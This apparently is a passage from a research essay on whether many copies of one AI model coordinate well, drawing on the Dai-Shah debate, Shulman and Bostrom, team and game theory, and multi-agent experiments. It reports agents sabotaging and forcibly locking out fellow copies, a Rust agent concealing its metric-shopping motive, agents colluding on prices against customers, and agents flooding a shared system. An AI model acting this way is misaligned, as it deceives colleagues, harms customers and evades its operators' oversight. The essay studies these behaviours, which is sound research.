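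Companies monitor employees partly because employees' goals can differ from the company's. Managers check expense claims, for example, and auditors check the managers. A company of loyal AI copies could stop checking for theft and idleness, but it would still need some monitoring, because the same checks also catch honest mistakes, which copies still make.

*Costly signalling* means spending money or effort to prove something that others wouldn't believe if you just said it. For example, an employee stays at the office until nine so that her boss will think she is committed. A copy can report how much work it has done, and the boss can believe it.

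Buyers run into a related problem when only the seller knows how good something is. Owners of good used cars can't prove that their cars are good, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth, and those owners stop selling. Economists call this a "market for lemons". Similarly, when a manager offers to transfer an employee to another department, people there may wonder why the manager doesn't want to keep the employee.

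People also withhold information when they bargain. Dai's example is a monopolist who doesn't know what each customer would pay. Suppose three customers value a software licence at $100, $60 and $30, and supplying one costs $10. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, $60 is the most profitable. The third customer then doesn't buy, although the licence is worth $20 more to him than it costs to supply. A seller who knew all three values could charge each customer a penny less than the licence was worth to them and sell to all three. But the customers won't reveal their values, because they would pay less by naming lower figures. Two departments of copies could tell each other the truth, charge each other what things cost, and make every worthwhile trade. Dai expects the same benefit when monopolies in different industries merge.

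The last item on his list is the bad *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, even though everybody would do better if they all changed. Suppose each of two departments can pad its budget request, which gains it $3 million and costs the other department $4 million. A department that cares only about itself will pad, because it gains by doing so whatever the other does. Both pad, and each ends up $1 million worse off. Copies running the departments wouldn't pad if they cared about the company's total, because each padded request lowers that total by $1 million.

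### Willing workers who don't know the plan

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Dai that he found the argument compelling, but that shared goals wouldn't remove problems caused by "information asymmetry". Dai used the phrase as economists do, for cases where people can't rely on each other to reveal what they know because their values differ. Shah meant that different copies have different information, and that moving it between them takes effort even if they are all honest. These are *information costs*. Dai suggested calling them "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences", and thought they would be much smaller.

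Shah wasn't sure. He said that when he worked in large companies, his aims hadn't conflicted with the company's, but the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining all of it to everyone might take so much effort that it is most efficient to leave people with only a partial understanding, even when they fully share the company's aims. He added that the parts of an organisation may also be good at different things.

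Dai answered that loyal divisions could run almost like separate companies, an idea he took from the economist Robin Hanson. A chief executive would step in only where coordination was worthwhile, and a division wouldn't need to understand the whole plan. He also pointed to Hanson's list of ways firms waste money, nearly all of which seemed to come from differing values. Shah said he was now more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other kind.

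Neither Shah nor Dai had measured anything. Shah relied on his own experience and Dai mainly on Hanson's list, so Shah's change of mind isn't strong evidence about the sizes. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what else interferes with coordination and got no answer.

Even if Shah was right to concede, his concession was about human firms. Principal-agent problems could account for most of these firms' coordination costs, and removing them could still leave large costs. Dai was also writing before companies ran thousands of agents based on language models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that people may hold long meetings to agree on a direction before they start, whereas for agents, passing on context takes about as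 much effort as acting on it. If so, sharing information takes a lot of effort relative to the work itself, as Shah suspected.

Shah and Dai agreed more readily about specialised systems. Shah pointed out that principal-agent problems probably arise between separate AI services that are each trained for a particular task. Dai accepted this and saw it as a reason why competition would favour copies of one general system. The imaginary company would probably face the same problems with any department whose copies it trained further towards a target of their own.

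### Copy clans and superorganisms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument before Dai, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* excerpts a passage in which he describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Such a group would avoid the inefficiencies that arise when people in a large group want different things. In another passage, which a reader quoted under Dai's post, Bostrom adds that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" could keep secrets better than a company, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

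Bostrom lists memory sharing as an advantage separate from goal coordination. He suggests that a billion copies could synchronize their databases so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Shared goals would make the copies willing to synchronize, but wouldn't make the databases small enough to read.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made an earlier version of the argument about emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the working of a particular person's brain. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In his scheme, an employer saves an emulation in its most productive state, starts a copy whenever a short job comes up, and deletes the copy when the job is done. Only copies that don't mind being replaced would go along with this.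 Shulman also gave a talk in January 2010 titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Shulman recognizes that copies start with the same motives but that experience may change their motives, so he has the superorganism delete each copy after a limited time and start a fresh one from the saved state. This keeps the goals the same, but it discards what the copy has learned, which is what the imaginary company wants to share. If the chip designer goes back to its saved state every evening, it can't drift away from the company's aims, but it also forgets what it learned about the testing tool's false alarms. Shulman allows for saving a new state after a copy has learned what a job requires. That state would include any changes to the copy's motives, so the company would have to test them again.

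Hanson objects to this trade-off in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, and that the single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that takes almost no effort to duplicate. He says that values in a large mind may be hard to separate from everything else, and that the parts' values may change as they adapt to local circumstances. Finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort.

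Current language models fit Hanson's description better, since a model's values are spread through the same weights as its knowledge of French grammar. A company that doesn't change the weights avoids one source of drift. But if it trains the contract-law copies on their own negotiations, it has no separate file of their values to check for whether they have also become more willing to mislead suppliers.

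Hanson also doubts that most of the gains require shared values, because property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values work together. He concedes that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would agree on values more easily and so coordinate "a bit better". Dai expects AGI to gain more from shared values. He says that emulations of different people have different values, so an employer who picks the best person for each job loses some unity. Copies of one AGI could specialise and "probably still maintain value alignment" with the whole.

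### Do copies with the same weights want the same thing?

A million copies of an AI may not act as one decision-maker, but the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counts them as one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines one to five companies that each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He says "basically 10 minds" would then get to decide almost everything.

But copies in different roles have different contexts. If θ again stands for the weights and cᵢ for the context of copy i, what the copy is trying to achieve is some function of both:

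goalᵢ = G(θ, cᵢ)

Copies with the same weights are guaranteed to share a goal only when the differences in their contexts don't affect it. Training may give every copy the same dislike of lying, whatever its job. But if the copy working as a contract lawyer is the only one told to cut the legal department's costs, the others may not share that goal.

Identical instructions can give copies different goals. Suppose two copies both read "finish your task before the shared computer shuts down for maintenance", and there is only time for one task. Each copy reads "your task" as its own, so they want different outcomes. Shulman saw this problem in emulations that care about their own survival, since each copy of a selfish person would put itself first. He thought the original would want to change this before copying, because someone who cares equally about two future copies does best if they care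 equally about each other.

A company could bring back the principal-agent problem without anybody noticing by giving its copies different targets. Suppose it tells the copies that handle support to close complaints quickly and the copies that design chips to avoid late changes. A support copy then reports what looks like a design fault. The design copy has a reason to blame the customer, because admitting the fault could force a late change. It also knows more about the chip than the company does and has a narrower aim, much as a lawyer paid by the hour does with a client.

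Dai would say that this designer isn't properly aligned. The copies he describes try to do what the chief executive wants, which is to produce chips that work. Such a copy would treat its target as a rough guide to what the company wants and report the fault anyway. Whether copies share goals therefore depends on what they do when an assignment no longer serves the people who gave it.

### Three copies and three languages

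Anthropic tested this in August 2026, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite one program in another programming language, but Anthropic gave each instance a different target language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. The conflicts ended in different ways. Anthropic counted an episode as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution, and as settled by force if one agent shut the others out. In some episodes two of the agents gave up, and in others the three never settled.

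| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |
| Sonnet 5 | The next most truces |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or with no settlement |

The second row comes from *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the results. The summary also ranks the two 4.6 models highest for settlements by force. Dozens of episodes with those models were unresolved when time ran out, while most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

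In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had received conflicting orders and that nobody was attacking them. They apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in. Dai's loyal copies ought to behave in roughly the same way, but before any sabotage. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed its victory to make peace.

Sometimes the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament, comparing how well the program ran in each language and keeping the winner. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers gave up their assignments gracefully. So although the truce succeeded, one agent hid its motives from two others with exactly the same weights. Dai expected copies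 to avoid withholding private information from each other in this way.

The copies in every episode had the same weights, so sharing weights doesn't by itself prevent conflict. But the same set-up led mostly to force or deadlock with some models and almost always to a truce with another, so what training has put into the weights matters a great deal. Anthropic warns that the results don't simply improve as models become more capable. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before they resolved anything, and a more capable model can use force sooner.

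Anthropic designed the task so that the three agents couldn't all succeed, so the results don't show how often a real company would create such conflicts. A company can also edit its agents' instructions, which it can't do with a manager's ambition. It can tell every copy to stop and ask when its task conflicts with another agent's. Somebody still has to foresee or notice the conflict, which is an information problem when there are thousands of sets of instructions.

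Companies may eventually rely less on instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many systems with several agents depended on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead. In a small example of this, the experiments by Zeng and colleagues rewarded every role only for the team's final answer. This reward gives all the roles the same goal during training, but an operator can still give them conflicting goals later.

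### Could copies cooperate without sharing goals?

Some writers think AIs would coordinate well even if their goals differed. Dai had argued this in an earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which suggests that AIs could merge their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. Two agents with functions U₁ and U₂ could agree to pursue

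U = a × U₁ + (1 − a) × U₂

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects their bargain. Neither would then have any reason to cheat the other.

A sceptic challenged this and three related ideas in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, an online discussion from 2023. The sceptic wrote that AIs increasingly look unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so merging them is no more realistic than merging people's. Dai replied that self-improving AIs will probably end up with explicit values, since these are harder to manipulate and make coordination easier. Until then, Dai added, they could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. Another reader suggested having two neural networks each score a situation and adding the scores. That would work only if each network's scores reflected its real goals, and an agent with something to gain could make sure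 they didn't.

This objection does little to weaken Dai's argument about copies, which he says applies to AGIs without explicit utility functions. The sceptic's other objections apply more directly to copies. One is that reading another AI's source code to check its intentions is like reading a person's brain scan, because nobody can yet interpret what is there. One reply was that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see the benefits of coordination and find a way round such obstacles, but this assumes most of what it is meant to prove.

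The sceptic also doubted that an AI could safely run another AI in a sealed test environment to see what it would do, because people find this hard. A commenter thought vastly superhuman AIs would do it better, but wasn't confident about AIs at around human level. Copies have an advantage here, because the contract lawyer can start a fresh agent with the chip designer's instructions and watch how it behaves. But this won't reliably predict what the designer would do unless the lawyer also has the designer's six months of notes.

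To the argument that similar training would give AIs similar aims, the sceptic replied that people are even more alike and still fall out. The answer was that if AI advances very fast, the AIs could be close branches of a single system. Kokotajlo asked about an extreme case, in which billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann ran on servers around the world and each thought they ought to be in charge. The sceptic didn't think the copies would decide anything together, because it isn't "trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of yourself". Most would end up working for whichever people had made them or worked with them most closely, and would take their goals from their assignments, as Anthropic's three agents did.

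The most technical answer came from decision theory. The two departments that pad their budgets are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Suppose the agents running them are copies, and p is the probability that one makes the same choice as the other. An agent that expects its own choice to be matched with probability p can then calculate its average result in millions of dollars:

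not padding: −4 × (1 − p)

padding: −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p)

Not padding is better if p is greater than 7/8. Two copies with nearly the same context might well be similar enough to meet that threshold, so each could cooperate out of pure self-interest, but copies that have spent six months in different jobs might not be. Many decision theorists also reject the calculation, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

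The commenter who gave this answer claimed that training on human feedback already makes models more inclined to reason in this way. Two of Anthropic's experiments gave different results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all turned selfish at the same moment, which lowered their rewards, even though they were similar enough for the calculation to favour cooperation. In a pricing game, three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each seeking its own profit, and they coordinated very well at their customers' expense without sharing a goal. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched one another's listed prices to the penny when they had no direct channel.

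## Which coordination problems remain when all agents want the same thing?

Shulman claimed that copies with stable, identical motives could solve collective action problems without any law to hold them to their part. (In a collective action problem, everybody gains if everybody contributes, but each would rather leave it to the others.) Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents with perfectly matched values may still coordinate badly, because many factors besides shared values affect coordination. He didn't say what those factors were, and Dai looked for a list without finding one.

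Economists and computer scientists have studied several such factors, mostly long before anyone could run a thousand copies of a language model.

### Who should tell what to whom

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* for groups whose members all receive the same payoff but know different things. Let x be the state of the world, yᵢ what agent i knows about it, and dᵢ the rule agent i uses to turn what it knows into an action. The team looks for the rules and the pattern of messages that maximise

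expected value of u(x, d₁(y₁), …, dₙ(yₙ)) − cost of the messages

All agents receive the same payoff, so none of them gains by lying. But sending a message uses resources and changes what the receiver knows, so the team still has to decide who tells what to whom.

Suppose a copy of a model working in customer support can tell from complaints whether a chip has a design fault. A chip designer must decide today whether to send the next version to the factory or recheck it first. The chance of a fault is 10%. Rechecking costs $20,000 and fixes any fault, while manufacturing a faulty chip costs $100,000. Without a report from the support copy, the designer sends the design off, because that costs $10,000 on average, which is less than the cost of rechecking. With a report, the designer rechecks only when there is a fault, which lowers the average cost to $2,000. The report saves $8,000 on average,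 so the support copy should write it only if writing and reading it cost less than that.

More generally, if the probability of a fault is p, the report is worth

min(100,000 × p, 20,000) − 20,000 × p

dollars. This is highest, at $16,000, when p is 20% and the designer could go either way. It falls to $2,000 when p is 90%, because the designer would have rechecked anyway, and to $80 when p is 0.1%.

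The two copies can save effort by agreeing that silence means no fault. The support copy then writes only when it sees one, and each message is worth sending if it costs less than $80,000. However, the designer can rely on silence only if it knows that somebody is watching the complaints, because a support copy that has shut down is also silent.

To calculate these figures, the support copy would have to know that a designer was about to send off a design, what the designer believed, and what a mistake would cost. It will rarely know any of this. A thousand copies make 999,000 possible sender-receiver pairs, and nobody can do the calculation for all of them.

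Making messages easier to send doesn't necessarily help with this. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* argues that coordination becomes more of a bottleneck as long-distance communication gets cheaper, because people evolved to coordinate face to face in small groups and now try to do it with strangers all over the world. One such problem is matching. People who make doilies know that somewhere there are customers who want them, but they have to find those customers. Similarly, the support copy can easily send its lesson to everyone, but it is hard to find the one colleague who needs it.

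### Planning for what a colleague might have seen

The copies could instead agree in advance on a complete plan, with an instruction for everything each might observe. Finding the best such plan is a *common-payoff problem*, in which several agents act separately and all receive the same reward. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues worked out how hard such problems can get in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002).

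In their model, each agent makes its own observation and chooses an action at every step. The agents' combined actions determine the reward and the next state of the world. A plan for one agent specifies an action for every sequence of observations it could have made. The question is whether any set of plans, one per agent, reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps.

| Who decides | What they can observe | Difficulty |
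|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole state | P-complete |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Part each, but the whole state between them | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents | Part each, and perhaps not the whole state between them | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits memory in the same way, but not time. NEXP contains problems where a computer may need exponential time just to check a proposed answer. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no method can solve every two-agent problem within the time P allows. If a widely held conjecture is also true, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

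Two agents have a harder problem than one because each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first agent can't see. An agent acting alone can work out how likely each state is from its own observations and act on that, but two agents have to choose together how each will respond to every sequence of observations it might receive.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a puzzle about tiling a square board, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents learns the location of one square and has to name a tile for it without knowing which square the other has. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agreed beforehand on a complete, legal tiling and both answer from it. The puzzle gives the board's width in binary, so twenty digits are enough to describe a board about a million squares wide. The puzzle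 then fits on a page, but the tiling the agents must agree on covers about a trillion squares.

The result concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, and a company's daily work may be nothing like that. For example, a support department whose customers have unrelated problems can do well if each copy serves its own customer. The result also applies to people, so it doesn't imply that copies plan worse than human staff.

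Even a highly intelligent model would have no fast, general method for coordinating its copies perfectly. Finding a plan that is guaranteed to be nearly the best is just as hard in general.

Frequent communication can make the problem much easier. If the agents could pool all their observations at every step without penalty, they would face the same problem as a single agent. Bernstein and colleagues mention a workable method for agents that share what they know at every step, even if the information arrives one step late. When agents share only every K steps, the number of cases that another method has to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. For illustration, 2 to the power 2ᴷ is 16 at K = 2 and over 4 billion at K = 5.

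### Stuck on the second-best plan

Planners often start with a workable plan and keep improving it. They can end up with a plan that no agent can improve by changing its own actions, even though the agents could do better by changing together. Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example where two agents receive 10 if both choose their best action, 5 if both choose an ordinary one, and 1 if they choose differently. If both have chosen ordinary actions, an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 5 to 1. This is a bad Nash equilibrium, like the one in which departments pad their budgets, but this one can persist even when the agents share a goal.

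Agents that learn by trial and error can easily get into this position. Suppose two agents each have one best action and nine ordinary ones, and both start by choosing at random. The best action earns 1.9 on average, because the other agent rarely matches it, while each ordinary action earns 4.6. Both agents therefore learn to avoid the action that would have earned them 10 if they had both chosen it.

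Colman and Gold (2017) point out in a review that orthodox game theory can't explain why players with a common interest choose the outcome that is best for all of them, even when the players know all the payoffs. In that theory, each player should give the best reply to what the other will do, so if the other is going to choose an ordinary action instead of the one needed for the best outcome, an ordinary action is the best reply. Colman and Gold favour theories of *team reasoning*, in which a player asks what the group should do and then does its part. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) found that how well people coordinated in such games was related to how strongly they identified with their group. If training gave copies of a model the habit of team reasoning, they could settle on the best pair of actions without communicating, provided they could recognise which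 pair was best.

### Knowing that the others know

Agents can agree on the best plan and still be unable to carry it out safely. Suppose the support and design departments want to move to a new record format at midnight, but the records will be corrupted if only one of them switches. Support sends a message proposing tonight. It won't switch until it knows that the message arrived, so design sends a confirmation. But design doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived.

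In the *coordinated attack problem*, two generals will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used the problem to analyse what agents must know to act together. No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. If a procedure worked with as few delivered messages as possible, the general who sent the last message couldn't tell whether it had arrived, so he would attack either way. The other general would then also have to attack either way, or the first would sometimes attack alone. The last message would therefore be unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption. So the only safe procedures are those that need no messages, such as never attacking.

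The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds one level to this chain, so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge.

Companies get round this by accepting a small risk. If 1% of messages go missing independently, the support department can send its proposal three times and then switch whether or not it gets a reply, with a one-in-a-million chance of switching alone. The company can also store the format setting in one place that both departments read, so that a single change switches both.

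Copies start with an advantage because the operator can give them all the same instructions and tell them that every copy has those instructions. This makes the instructions common knowledge to the extent that the copies can trust that statement. What a copy learns later isn't common knowledge. Identical goals are also less useful if the copies don't know they share them, because an agent that distrusts another may hold back or defend itself.

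### When everybody picks the same task

Copies can also fail to divide work between them, a problem people rarely have to this degree. Two agents with the same weights and the same context, and no randomness in how they choose, will choose the same action. If there are two tasks to do, both agents will do the same one. As long as they keep observing the same results, they will keep making the same choices. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because both become more intelligent in the same way.

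Random choice helps a little. If n agents each pick one of n tasks at random, the probability that they all pick different tasks is n!/nⁿ, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The average share of tasks that at least one agent picks is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

| Agents and tasks | Chance that all pick different tasks | Average share of tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
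| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 63% |

If a thousand copies each chose one of a thousand tasks at random, about 370 tasks would be left untouched. Numbering the agents solves this problem, because agent 1 can take task 1, agent 2 can take task 2, and so on, without sending any messages. If the tasks aren't known in advance, the agents can use a shared list that lets only one of them claim each task.

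Language models usually choose their output partly at random, but when one answer is much more probable than the others, most copies still give it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that when 30 agents running on the same model started together to build a game, 18 created a branch (a separate working version of the program) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A company that wants copies to choose at random should therefore have them run a random number generator rather than ask them to think of something.

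Communication alone may not keep agents from making similar choices and running into similar failures. Anthropic told another group of agents to work together and each build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects less conformity in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and may run on different companies' models.

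### Crowding a shared resource

Copies can also all try to use a shared resource at the same moment. When Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, so the agents didn't entirely want the same thing. But agents that cared equally about everyone's jobs could still have clogged the system if each believed that frequent requests would get more work done.

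Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simpler version with three or four agents. In each round, every agent decides separately whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve only C of them. If no more than C agents ask, those that asked gain a point and the rest lose one. If more ask, the resource is overloaded, so those that asked lose a point and the rest gain one. The agents see the totals from recent rounds but can't talk to each other.

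When four agents share a resource that can serve only two at a time, and each flips a fair coin to decide whether to request it, they overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller language models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson think this happens because agents that reason alike about the same history make the same choice. After a few quiet rounds, every agent concludes that it is safe to ask, so they all ask at once and overload the resource.

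Their evidence for this explanation is weak, and they warn that the comparison between large and small models may partly reflect other differences between the runs. Agents can also cause overloads just by asking too often. If three agents compete for one unit and each independently asks for it 80% of the time, they overload it in 90% of rounds. When Mori and Johnson told three agents to be optimistic, the agents overloaded it in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. Another result is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% figure. Of the 20 agents in the large-model experiments with four players, 19 fell into a group whose members, on average, took part in an overload in only about a fifth of rounds.

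Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the best arrangement depends on how scarce the resource is. He compared groups of seven agents, most of them very small models with 124 to 410 million weights. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, identical agents that each asked for it at random, with probability C/7, caused the fewest overloads, where C is the number of agents it could serve. Identical agents that also learned from their results caused the most, because all seven could end up making the same choice. When there was room for more than about 60% of the agents, a mixture of different models that learned brought overloads close to zero. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software, but with five stations it should pay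 for variety and learning.

The coin-flipping agents did well because their coins were independent, so having the same decision rule does no harm by itself. Suppose 1,000 copies share 500 places and each asks 45% of the time. If they choose independently, more than 500 of them ask in fewer than one round in a thousand. If they all make the same choice, all 1,000 ask in 45% of rounds and nobody asks in the rest. Johnson calculated the coin-flipping agents' results mathematically, and somebody had to know the capacity and the number of agents to set the coins correctly.

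Numbered agents can do better still by taking turns. If seven agents share two places, each can have a place in two rounds out of every seven, with no round overloaded. The agents in these experiments couldn't arrange this because they couldn't talk and had no timetable, but a company can easily give its copies a timetable.

### Several copies on one job

Duplicating work can be useful when a single attempt may fail. Wolfe and colleagues studied agents that copy themselves to improve their chances of completing a difficult task, much as a wireless network may send several copies of the same data. Each copy uses more resources, and only the best result counts. When they split, the copies agree on what each will do, then work without communicating further.

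In one simulation, copies cross narrow bridges and can fall if they randomly slip. When slips were independent, sending three copies across the same short, risky bridge was often worthwhile. If each copy has a 60% chance of crossing, there is a 93.6% chance that at least one of three will cross. Without slips, one copy was enough. One was also usually best when slips were frequent and costs were high, because even three copies couldn't reliably get across.

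In another version, one of the three bridges was broken in each trial, and nobody knew which. Two copies on the same bridge were both lost if that bridge was broken, so they would succeed two times in three if nothing else went wrong, while two copies on different bridges would always succeed. Wolfe and colleagues found that their learning method spread its copies out.

Copies of a language model can fail on the same problems because they share the same weights. Suppose each copy fails on 40% of problems, and half of these failures come from blind spots that all the copies share. Then 20% of the problems are unsolvable for every copy, and each copy fails independently on a quarter of the rest. Three copies will solve about 79% of the problems between them, rather than the 93.6% they would solve if all their failures were independent, and even a hundred copies can't solve more than 80%. A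 company that wants to do better would need to give the copies different methods or information, or use another model.

### When being alike helps

A copy can often predict what other copies will do by asking what it would do in their place, which helps when the agents need to make the same choice. Of the 30 agents building a game, 18 chose the same branch name, so those 18 could have met on one branch without exchanging a message. Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of choosing the same name, even though the number of possible names was almost unlimited. Copies should be similarly good at guessing where another copy has saved a file or what it means by an abbreviation.

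Copies' ability to predict one another can be useless when they need to make different choices. If one copy predicts that the others will avoid a crowded resource, that copy has a reason to use it. But the others have the same reason, so the prediction is wrong. Mori and Johnson therefore treat unpredictability as a safety mechanism.

Numbering the copies makes prediction useful again. If the lowest-numbered free copy always takes the oldest task, each copy can work out the whole allocation, as long as it can see which copies are free and which tasks are waiting. Copies are also likely to interpret an ambiguous rule the same way, so even if they misread it, they will probably agree on who does what.

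A copy can predict another well only while it knows roughly what the other knows. Copies started from the same saved context will predict each other best on their first day, when they are also most likely to choose the same task by accident. Six months later, a copy working as a contract lawyer and one working as a chip designer will seldom do this, but neither will be able to guess what the other has learned or needs to be told.

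## How well do many copies of one model work together in tests?

Copies that can't infer what the others have learned have to exchange that information and then act on it. Researchers test how well current models do this by dividing information or work among several copies and comparing the result with that of one agent given all of it.

### When each copy has part of the data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that best isolates this question. Between 2 and 100 copies of one model each received an equal share of some data, and all had to find a single answer that depended on every share. No copy had a special role or a goal of its own. The copies could communicate for up to 100 rounds before answering, and the success rate is the proportion that submitted the right answer. The 1,620 experiments covered every combination of 30 tasks, six group sizes, three models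 and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files).

The tasks have three levels, which differ in how much the copies must communicate. At level I, one copy can collect a short result from each of the others. To find the largest number in the data, for example, it only needs the largest number from each copy's share. At level II, each copy depends mainly on its neighbours, as in a running total, where the second copy needs the first copy's sum before it can finish. At level III, any copy may need data from any other. Sorting a list is an example, because a number in the last share may belong at the beginning.

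Liu and colleagues measured what working together costs with the formula

coordination cost = 1 − SR(N = k) / SR(N = 1)

where SR(N = k) is the success rate of k copies and SR(N = 1) is the success rate of one agent that receives all the data. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and two copies succeed 41% of the time, the cost is 1 − 41/80, or 49%. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI.

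| Level | One agent, two shares of data | Two copies | Cost | One agent, 50 shares of data | 50 copies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| II | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| III | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |

The single agent did much worse with 50 shares because it had 25 times as much data to handle. The 50 copies had only one share each, but as a group they still did worse than the single agent.

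The exact sizes of these losses are doubtful. With two copies, the model's success rates average 62% in the table, but the paper's overall results give 34%. Both sets of results show the decline. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, fell from 61.2% with two copies to 18.1% with a hundred, and never succeeded at level III with 50 or more.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often obtained the information they needed but failed to combine it. The best evidence is in the agents' logs. In 28.6% of the runs they analysed, an agent had received all the data and still got the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. They also cite DeepSeek's scores at level I, which were 88.0% for partial correctness and 62.0% for fully correct answers. This evidence is less direct, because partial correctness at that level measures how close an answer is to the right one, not what data the agents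 had received.

The most common failure was submitting an answer too early, which happened in 37.2% of runs. In one group of 100, an agent submitted 208 after hearing from only 28 agents, when the right answer was 114. In 29.9% of runs, the copies submitted different answers. These categories overlap. The copies therefore often had trouble gathering information or agreeing on a result, as well as combining the information.

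The copies were fairly good at working out who should talk to whom. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the best arrangement for that task. At level III the same habit was harmful. Runs where one agent collected the information never succeeded, while 33.3% of other runs did, probably because the collecting agent had too much to process. The copies didn't run out of context, since DeepSeek used only 7.5% of its context window on average.

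Liu and colleagues tested models from 2025 and ran each configuration once. The agents could send messages, read them and submit answers, but they couldn't run programs. A company would never ask its copies to sort a long list without a program. Liu and colleagues also compared the groups with an agent that can see everything. No single agent could read everything a thousand copies record in a day, so a group that achieves half as much as an ideal agent may be the best the company can get.

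### When the common facts are misleading

The instructions in *SILO-BENCH* told the agents that they needed one another's data, but a copy in a real job may not realise that what it knows would change a colleague's mind.

In August 2026 Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. The agents discussed each decision and then voted. For example, all four might know that one building is cheap and close to the station, while only one knows that its foundations are cracking. The shared facts favour that building, so to choose correctly, the one agent has to mention the cracks and the others have to take them seriously.

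Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 episodes. Groups running on the other Claude models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, worse than guessing, because the common facts pointed to the wrong answer. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Compared with that agent, the groups lost about 15% with Mythos 5 and between 64% and 83% with the other models, by the formula from *SILO-BENCH*.

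Human groups make the same mistake. People tend to discuss what everybody already knows, and someone with an unusual fact doesn't mention it or drops it once the others agree. Copies may be more prone to this, since four copies that read the same misleading facts will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. Their agreement adds hardly any evidence, even though it looks like confirmation.

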